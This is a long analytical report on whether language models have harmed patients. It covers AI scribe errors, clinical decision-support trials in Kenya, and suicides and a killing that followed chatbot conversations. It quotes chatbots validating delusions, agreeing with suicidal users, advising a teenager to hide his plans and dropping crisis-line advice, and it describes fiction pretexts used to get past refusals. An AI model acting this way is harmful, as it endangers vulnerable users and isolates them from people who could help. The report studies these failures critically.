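To measure danger, it helps to separate errors of commission, where the advice itself is harmful, from errors of omission, where the answer leaves out something the person needed. Telling Winters to keep still would be an error of commission, and failing to send him to hospital would be an error of omission. The answer that the bromide patient's doctors got also contained an error of omission, because it lacked a health warning. *First, Do NOHARM*, a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to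 specialists, counts the two types separately. Most of the harmful errors it found were omissions.

A safety filter that blocks dangerous statements will do little about omissions, because every sentence in the answer may be true. A family reading a chat log can recognise a harmful instruction, but it may take a doctor to notice a question that ChatGPT should have asked.

### Why a pretend patient may behave differently

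Experiments such as Bean and colleagues' use participants who are not ill. The computer scientist Reiter excluded such experiments when he looked for evidence of real-world harm. He argues that real patients care much more about the answer and often already have knowledge and preconceptions. In other research, he has seen real patients behave differently from people pretending to be patients.

The experiments could overstate or understate the danger to real patients. Someone in severe pain may call an ambulance whatever the chatbot's answer is, and real patients may describe their symptoms better than volunteers because they can feel them. But a person who is afraid of hospitals or wants to stop taking a drug may keep asking until they get the answer they hoped for, which a volunteer paid to read a scenario has no reason to do.

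Experimental sessions are also short, whereas Winters used ChatGPT for more than a year, with a memory feature that carried details of his health and faith from one conversation to the next. If the warnings disappeared over those months, a test that starts each case with a fresh chat would not detect the change.

### Reiter's search for harm to real patients

Reiter asked his contacts, by email and on social media, for papers and data on people who had come to harm after using chatbots for their own health. He found little apart from published case reports and websites that collect incidents. His search was informal, not a systematic review, so he may have missed studies.

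He found one trial with real patients, in which 100 people used AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, a few days before an appointment. Doctors watched every session and could stop it if they saw a risk of harm. They never stopped one, but in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor error.

This is encouraging, but 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. When no harm occurs in a sample of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 people. To show that serious harm affects fewer than one person in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no cases. The patients in the trial also had an appointment coming up and a doctor watching, unlike someone alone at home.

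The Danish study of psychiatric notes covers far more people. Olsen and colleagues searched records from September 2022 to June 2025 in a population of 1.5 million and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by strengthening a delusion or worsening mania. That was less than 0.1% of the psychiatric service's patients. This figure is not the risk per chatbot user, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot. A search of psychiatric notes would also miss most cases like Winters's, where the harm was a blood clot.

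Reiter concludes that chatbots are usually safe but harm a few people, mainly through their effects on mental health. He also thinks they can do a lot of good, especially for people who would otherwise get their health information from TikTok. Both claims could be true even if chatbots caused a substantial number of deaths. Reiter estimates that hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots health questions. If 300 million people did so in a year and bad advice killed one in a million of them, 300 people would die. A trial of 100 patients would almost certainly not include any of them.

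## Have language models used by clinicians harmed patients?

AI tools have put false information into real patients' medical records, and in one large test about a third of AI-written notes contained a significant error. Two studies of an LLM in Kenyan clinics covered almost 50,000 patient visits and found no death that its advice had caused. This is weak evidence that such deaths don't happen, because patients' charts rarely record what a model contributed to their care.

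### Four uses, and the checks on them

An ambient scribe is software that records a visit, transcribes the conversation with speech recognition, and uses an LLM to draft a clinical note from the transcript for the doctor to correct and sign. Doctors and hospitals also use LLMs to summarise charts, answer patients' messages and suggest diagnoses.

| Use | How an error could reach a patient | Main check |
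|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | The note leaves out an allergy, and another doctor relies on it months later | The doctor who saw the patient reads and signs the note |
| Summarising charts | The summary leaves out a diagnosis buried in hundreds of pages | The reader can open the full chart |
| Answering messages | The draft tells a patient with a warning sign to wait | A nurse or doctor edits the draft before sending it |
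| Suggesting diagnoses | The doctor accepts a wrong suggestion and stops looking | The doctor examines the patient and decides |

All of these checks depend on a busy person who is often using the model to save time. The check on notes should be the strongest, because the doctor was in the room and may remember what the patient said. To check a chart summary properly, the doctor would have to read the chart, which is the work the summary is supposed to save. It is still unclear how well doctors catch bad suggestions, but one trial tested this by giving them wrong advice from an LLM.

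### How often are AI-written notes wrong?

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. Some consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors, some came from an American research collection, and the researchers wrote the rest.

AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes. A filter for importance cut the list to 5,898, and two models from different companies then tried to refute each one using the transcript. After this check, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Some of these errors, such as invented names and dates, would be less likely in a hospital that connects the scribe to the patient's record. Excluding those, 24.8% of the notes had at least one error.

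Many of the errors involved allergies and medicines, where a mistake can be dangerous. Others were records of things that never happened. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in one case after the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes another example from the study, in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded the splint as applied.

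The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. In a sample of the notes, between 28% and 97% had at least one error, depending on the standard. The one-in-three figure comes from near the strict end of that range. Two doctors checked 33 of the errors that the models had upheld and agreed with 32 of them. One of them also reviewed nine that the models had rejected and thought all nine were real errors.

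As with chatbot advice, omissions in AI-drafted notes are harder to catch than false statements, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. In a pilot with real visits, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. The true rate may be higher, because the physicians could have forgotten some of the omitted details themselves.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. In one comparison, by a company that sells an AI scribe, 31% of the AI notes contained invented information, as did 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. If those figures are right, switching to the scribe would add about 11 notes with invented information per hundred. In another comparison, of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality.

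Doctors are supposed to catch these errors when they read the notes before signing them. At the rate reported in *One note in three*, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have to find about eight faulty notes among 17 with nothing important wrong, and could easily start skimming.

### Errors in real patients' records

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in National Health Service records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and regulators treated none of them as a medical device. Some of these errors may have come from speech recognition, which can transcribe a drug's name incorrectly before the LLM receives the transcript.

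Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports a clearer case of fabrication. A patient who had agreed to AI transcription of her visit later found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter and was able to object. If a patient never sees such an error, she can't correct it, and a later doctor might withhold a painkiller or misread her symptoms because of it.

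An error like this could contribute to a patient's death without anyone tracing it to the LLM. Suppose an LLM scribe leaves out that a patient takes aspirin every day. Months later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes a blood thinner, and the patient dies of a bleed. The death certificate records the bleed. An investigator finds a note signed by a doctor and a prescription that looked reasonable given the chart. If the clinic has deleted the recording of the visit, the investigator may have no way to find out that the patient mentioned the aspirin and the LLM left it out.

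Malpractice claims have the same problem. A family's lawyer would probably begin with the doctor who signed the note or wrote the prescription, and might never learn that the clinic used an AI scribe. A settlement could then keep the details private.

Reporting systems are only starting to cover AI errors. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to them in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff can report an AI error only if they recognise it as one. Reiter adds that health providers may be reluctant to share data on harm because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation.

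Hospitals also often measure things other than harm to patients. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review which found that health systems were tracking whether users liked their scribes but neglecting basic patient safety. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (Patient Safety Learning, 2026) summarises a hospital study of documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients. These measures are useful, but a hospital could do well on all of them and still have a scribe that occasionally leaves out a life-threatening allergy.

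### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from real patient care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda built a decision-support system called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check for mistakes during a visit.

When the clinical officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow produces a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

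*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of the records without knowing which group each came from. After an initial adjustment period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

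Few of those errors were disasters. Judging by the published figures, the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. A missing follow-up plan could count as an error. Of the patients who answered a call eight days later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

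The panel could judge only what the clinicians had written. AI Consult led them to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Staff from OpenAI and Penda ran the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result.

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, and two of them concerned deaths:

- A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who did not have the tool. AI Consult was running silently and produced several red alerts calling for a closer look at the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.
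- An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who did have the tool. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Neither death passes the third test, because there is no sign that the model's output changed what anyone did. If anything, the two cases suggest that the model could have helped. The reviewers could determine the model's role in each death only because the study had stored the model's alerts, which an ordinary chart might not contain.

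In three other reports from the group with AI Consult, the tool failed to suggest a safer option. One patient received a drug that doctors should not give in the first three months of pregnancy. The reviewers concluded that AI Consult had not changed the course of these visits or created any new risk. They are probably right, but a false "all clear" can do harm by discouraging a second look, which would be hard to detect afterwards.

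### A randomised trial of the same tool

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested a near-identical version of AI Consult in a trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

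Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction of the difference changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult, while at another only 90 of 675 did. Neither result is statistically significant. The researchers estimated that the true effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one extra failure per 1,000 patients.

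NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, opened with the improvement in clinicians' decisions. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with AI Consult. Both studies found care that looked better on paper, but neither showed that patients recovered more often.

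Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. But the group with the tool had only about 4,700 patients, too few to rule out rare deaths caused by it. By the same rule of thumb as for Google's AMIE trial, the rate of such deaths could be as high as one in 1,600, or about 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This is an upper limit, and the true number could well be zero.

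The trial also left out patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom good or bad advice would have mattered most. According to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital stays.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. This suggests that clinicians often passed over good advice, so having them check a model's output can keep useful advice from patients as well as mistakes.

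A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her find a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. Her story is plausible, but as with claims of harm, it's hard to know what would have happened without the tool.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Newer systems can be much better at diagnosis than the doctors they compete with in tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its system that organises AI models into a simulated panel of medical experts. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system receives each case in stages. It chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its possible diagnoses as the results come in.

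Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

This is strong evidence of diagnostic ability, but we can't estimate from it how many deaths MAI-DxO would prevent. The patients were simulated, so the answers affected nobody's treatment or survival. The physicians worked alone, while a real patient with a baffling illness would usually see specialists, who might find the answer in time. In some cases, a correct diagnosis may not save the patient, because treatment does little or the doctor is already giving the right drug for the wrong reason. The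 study also used a journal's hardest cases, whereas most patients in a clinic have something minor, and a system that looks for rare diseases could send many of them for needless and sometimes risky tests.

Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, starting with triage in the emergency department. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, which should show whether it is as accurate with real patients as it was in simulation. To find out whether it saves lives, a hospital would have to let its answers affect the care of some patients and not others, and follow enough patients to compare deaths in the two groups.

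## What happened in the suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots?

In the best-known cases, chatbots went along with the suicidal thoughts or delusions of people who needed someone to challenge them. Some of the same chatbots had also told these people to get help, in one case dozens of times. The logs make it likely that the conversations influenced what people did. It is much less certain that the dead would otherwise have lived. (Anyone in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

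### The Belgian man and Eliza

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and used the chatbot as an outlet. The chat logs, which his widow gave to reporters, reportedly show Eliza encouraging his belief that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed his life. Eliza asked why he had not died sooner if he wanted to die, and wrote that they would live together in paradise.

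Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, a small open model from 2021. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the app would now show a helpful message beneath discussions of unsafe topics. When Vice reporters tried the app, it still discussed methods of suicide.

His widow believes he would be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. She can judge this better than any outsider, but his anxiety began before the chats and might have led to his death without them.

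### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI, died in February 2024. He had become intensely attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, and had withdrawn from other people. His mother alleges that in their last conversations, after he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

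She understands this as an invitation to die. It could also be an ordinary line in a romance, which the model continued without connecting "home" with death. Even then, the reply would be hard to excuse, because a person who had read his earlier messages would have been alarmed. The New York Times reported that in an earlier exchange the chatbot, still in character, had told him not to hurt himself. The newspaper also reported that a therapist had seen him five times and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

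The psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student surveyed reported harms in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They wrote that Character.AI promised guardrails for minors, suicide-prevention pop-ups and a larger safety team after complaints that its chatbots exposed children to sexual content and grooming. They found that harmful role-play bots were still on the site. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats.

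### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework the previous September, and by late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness, anxiety and suicide. The *First Amended Complaint* that his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, filed against OpenAI quotes many of his chats with GPT-4o.

The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, commented on his plans and offered to draft a suicide note. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it replied that he did not owe them his survival. It wrote of his brother that "he's only met the version of you you let him see". When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

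OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that he had got information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

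Adam had other troubles. He had lost his place on the basketball team, a bowel condition had worsened, and he had moved to online schooling. His grandmother and his dog had died. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that the family had no idea he was suicidal. When they first opened his phone, they expected to find evidence of bullying. But OpenAI's lawyers say Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people and they had ignored him. Both could be true, because parents can miss a hint that seems obvious to the teenager giving it.

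The two sides also count ChatGPT's messages differently. A Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*. OpenAI's count of 100 also includes advice to talk to someone he trusted. Adam's father saw messages suggesting a helpline "again and again" in the chat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

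The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The count is weak evidence by itself, because ChatGPT's replies are usually much longer than the messages they answer, and many of its warnings would have contained the word. ChatGPT's advice that Adam hide his plans is stronger evidence against it.

### Alice Carrier

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is unusually informative because the lawyers also quote replies they consider appropriate.

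Carrier began by asking ChatGPT technical questions in November 2023. When she asked about suicidal thoughts in March 2024, ChatGPT, then running an older model, told her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. GPT-4o also encouraged her to seek human contact when she mentioned self-harm in January 2025.

By the summer its replies had changed. On 1 June she wrote about suicide, and it replied that she needed someone to sit with her in the darkness: "Let me be that person." A month later it suggested a crisis line. When she objected that such lines only call the police or hang up, it dropped the suggestion, wrote that calling one could indeed "feel downright dangerous" and added, "So I'm not going to push that. Not tonight." It also wrote that it would not help her die. But when she wrote that she saw no other way out, it replied that in her place it would probably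 feel the same, that "maybe this is just the end".

Early in the complaint, the lawyers quote GPT-4o's last words to Carrier, "I'm with you", as if they were about her death. Later they quote the whole passage, in which ChatGPT was asking how she wanted to respond to her partner, and the difference shows why full logs matter. The surrounding replies were still harmful, because they disparaged her partner, whom Carrier was desperate not to lose.

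When Carrier was in high school, doctors diagnosed her with borderline personality disorder, which considerably raises the risk of suicide. She had told ChatGPT about an earlier attempt. On her last day, a friend set out to visit her but found that her own bus pass had expired. The friend offered to take a taxi, but Carrier told her not to come. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Carrier used is no longer available, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

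### Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him.

Soelberg called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend, and posted many of their conversations online. ChatGPT told him that he was not insane and that his risk of delusion was "near zero". It agreed with his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through the vents of his car. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a receipt from a Chinese restaurant, it praised his eye and said the receipt contained symbols connected with his mother and a demon.

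His troubles began long before the chats. He divorced in 2018 and moved in with his mother, and police reports from then on describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT accepted every delusional idea her son raised and built those ideas into a whole imagined world. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. But the Journal found that, in the public chats, ChatGPT suggested the emergency services because he said he had been poisoned. That advice might have led him to a doctor, but it also treated the poisoning as real.

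The chats Soelberg posted show ChatGPT supporting the belief that probably made him kill his mother, but they contain no discussion of killing her. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the Economic Times's claim that this was the first time an AI chatbot had convinced someone to commit murder. Soelberg chose which chats to post, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest.

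### Other lawsuits filed in 2026

Carrier's lawyers said that by June 2026 OpenAI faced 18 similar suits in a coordinated California proceeding. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide at 36, has brought a similar suit against Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had convinced his son that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, is also suing OpenAI. The gunman had consulted ChatGPT while preparing the attack. His questions pose a different problem from Soelberg's delusions, because a dangerous person can use correct information.

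In October Tech Justice Law announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents' lawyers say ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, an existing illness is a less likely explanation than in the other cases, though Adam Raine's family had not noticed anything either.

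Habib's case may also weaken OpenAI's usual answer that the model is no longer available. His conversations took place over three months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, about ten weeks before he died, so at least the later conversations were presumably with a newer model.

Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived. They allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT gave them psychosis.

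### Why chatbots agree with people in crisis

Developers usually refine a model by having people compare its answers, then training it to produce the kind those people prefer. People tend to like answers that agree with them. If raters reward agreement a little too often, training can give the model a habit of agreeing with users, called sycophancy. This can happen even if the model has no goal of pleasing anyone.

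The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in late April 2025 released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the one that kept flattery in check.

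Both the Raine and Carrier lawyers quote this admission, but the update cannot have affected Adam, who died two weeks before its release, and OpenAI had withdrawn it two months before Carrier's last conversations. The episode shows that training on ratings can produce sycophancy, and the versions before and after may have been sycophantic to a milder degree.

Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) connects the Raine case with a study in *Science* that measured the harm from sycophancy. People in the study who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, but they also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. GPT-4o's comments about Carrier's partner could have had the same effect, though the study's participants were not suicidal.

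The families also accuse OpenAI of deliberately building ChatGPT to keep people talking. OpenAI denies this, saying, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention." But The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Whether OpenAI did this deliberately matters a lot for blame but less for explaining the logs, because a model trained only to get good ratings might also learn to end every reply with an invitation to continue.

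Adam's parents also blame changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. From May 2024, OpenAI instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. There is a good argument for this change, because a flat refusal can feel like one more rejection to someone in crisis. But in these logs, GPT-4o often kept agreeing when it should have stopped.

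### Long conversations and memory

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

A likely reason is that the model computes each word from all the text so far. After hundreds of messages in which both sides treat life as hopeless, another hopeless message is a natural continuation. A model that has learned its safety rules mainly from short exchanges may also apply them less firmly in long ones.

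The Raines' lawyers read OpenAI's published test results as showing that GPT-4o's answers met the standard on self-harm instructions 100% of the time in a test of single questions, but 73.5% of the time in a later test of conversations with several turns. The later test was also meant to be harder, so conversation length may not account for the whole drop.

Carrier's logs only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o still gave her a crisis number the day before she died, so its safety training had not disappeared. But the model backed down when she argued, which looks more like sycophancy.

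ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI turned on by default, adds saved details to the text the model processes in later conversations. Soelberg used it, so he did not have to explain his theories to "Bobby" again, and a new chat could begin with the supposed plot against him already treated as fact. Memory should also make a chatbot safer, because it can record that a user has attempted suicide. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT used stored details about Adam to seem closer to him, while its instructions made it assume good intentions each time he asked something dangerous.

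This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for sycophancy. The complaints show that memory was on, but not that it changed the replies. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations with memory on and off.

### Fiction and secrecy

Chatbots refuse some questions unless the user gives an innocent reason. OpenAI says Adam got around warnings by pretending he was "building a character". The New York Times reported that ChatGPT itself had told him it could discuss suicide for fiction. In Wales, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons before he murdered his mother in October 2025. The chatbot refused, then answered when he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers.

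This is hard to fix completely, because novelists do ask such questions. Fortune (2025) covered a RAND study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude regularly refused to answer the riskiest questions about suicide, and another study in which giving a pretext was enough to get past the warnings. But Adam had also sent ChatGPT photographs of his injuries, which were good reason to doubt that he was only asking for a story.

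Discouraging people from telling others may be the most dangerous behaviour in these logs, since a relative can do things that a chatbot can't, such as staying with someone overnight. Frances and Ramos describe another man who followed a chatbot's instructions to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family. This behaviour probably comes from the same tendency to agree. If a user feels that nobody understands him, an agreeable chatbot confirms it, and a warm one adds that it understands him. ChatGPT was inconsistent, though, and also told Adam many times to talk to someone.

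### Is "AI psychosis" a real illness?

Journalists and some doctors use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone loses touch with reality during heavy use of a chatbot. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychiatrists generally accept that these people are ill, but many object to the name.

Some psychiatrists prefer a term such as "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis", because psychosis usually means more than false beliefs. It can include hallucinations and disordered thinking, while most of the reported chatbot cases mainly involve delusions. The term "AI psychosis" also implies that AI is the cause. People who are becoming psychotic have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, and someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night with a chatbot because he is already ill. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who reviewed Soelberg's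 chats, saw "common psychotic themes of paranoia and persecution" in them.

But a television can't answer a viewer's questions, whereas Soelberg could ask a chatbot whether he was deluded and be personally assured that he was not. That makes it more plausible that a chatbot can worsen a delusion than that a broadcast can. It is harder to show that a chatbot can start one in a healthy person. Frances and Ramos include a man with no history of mental illness whom a chatbot convinced that he was living in a simulation, but they call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal". As noted earlier, a review of such reports found none that had established a causal relationship.

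### What the companies changed

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored GPT-4o for paying users within days because many of them complained. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. By then, one OpenAI developer had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", according to The Decoder.

GPT-5 was better but still made many mistakes at first. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations, an update in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable responses from 77% to 91% for suicide, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. Because the tests used hard cases, the 9% failure rate for suicide does not apply to ordinary conversations about it. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52% fewer bad answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

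In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if their child seems to be in danger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact, and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to catch risk that emerges gradually. These changes address the weaknesses seen in the Raine logs, but it is too early to tell how many deaths they prevent.

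In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm because the conversations are so private. By then it had already banned the account of the person who would kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Staff had debated alerting the authorities, but the company decided that the threat did not meet its threshold for doing so. It has since changed its guidelines on when to notify the police.

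A lower threshold for alerting the police to suicide risk might save some people and drive others away. Carrier distrusted crisis lines partly because she thought they would call the police. If she had expected ChatGPT to do the same, she might have told it nothing. Alerting a contact the user has chosen seems a better first step.

### The four tests

All five cases pass the first two tests, because the deaths are established and the conversations took place with chatbots that run on LLMs.

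| Case | Model | Did its output change what someone did? | Would the death otherwise not have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Chai's version of GPT-J | Probably | Uncertain |
| Setzer | Character.AI's own model | Plausible, but the last message is ambiguous | Uncertain |
| Raine | GPT-4o, since retired | Probably. He seems to have followed its advice to hide his plans | Plausible but unproven |
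| Carrier | GPT-4o, since retired | Plausible. It supported her refusal to call a crisis line | Uncertain |
| Adams | GPT-4o, since retired | Probably, by strengthening her son's delusions | Uncertain |

The evidence on the third test is much better for these deaths than in war or insurance, because the chatbot's messages survive and the person's replies often show how they took them. Nobody has published anything Claude wrote about Minab, if it wrote anything, and the families in the Lokken case cannot see how nH Predict's estimate affected a reviewer's decision.

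But the chat logs don't cover the rest of the person's life, so the chatbot may look like the main influence only because its conversations were recorded. People may also write things to a chatbot that they don't fully mean, or leave out what troubles them most.

The fourth test is harder here than in most of the military cases. A missile kills people who would otherwise have lived, whereas several of these people were already at high risk. They might still have lived, because suicidal crises often pass and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Someone who gets through a crisis may live for decades, so even a modest influence during it could determine whether they survive.

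It is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Sophie, a 29-year-old American, died in February 2025 after months of talking to a ChatGPT "therapist" that had advised her to get more help. Her mother told WKBW that the family can't know whether, without ChatGPT, Sophie would have been "more inclined to confide in a person". She might also have told nobody.

In Adam Raine's case, it is clearer what could have happened instead. He had proposed leaving a sign for someone to find, and ChatGPT advised against it. If it had told him to leave the sign or to wake his parents, they would probably have learned that night that he was in danger. They would then have had about two weeks to try to save him, though they might not have succeeded.

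## Do chatbots raise the number of suicides?

Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Some chat logs in court papers suggest that a chatbot made a death more likely, and some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. Because chatbots have a billion users, they could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths a year without the effect being visible in existing data.

A single case can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, however good the evidence. If a court read every message Adam Raine sent and concluded that he would have lived without ChatGPT, that would establish one death. The effect on the total also depends on how many people a chatbot persuaded to wait until morning or call a friend, and they are unlikely to appear in lawsuits because they have no reason to sue.

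### The deaths to expect if chatbots do nothing

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year covered by WHO's *Suicide data*. That is 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to UN News (2025). OpenAI passed a billion active users in July 2026, as CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported. If those users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, and chatbots make no difference, the expected number of deaths is:

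1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year, or about 1,700 a week.

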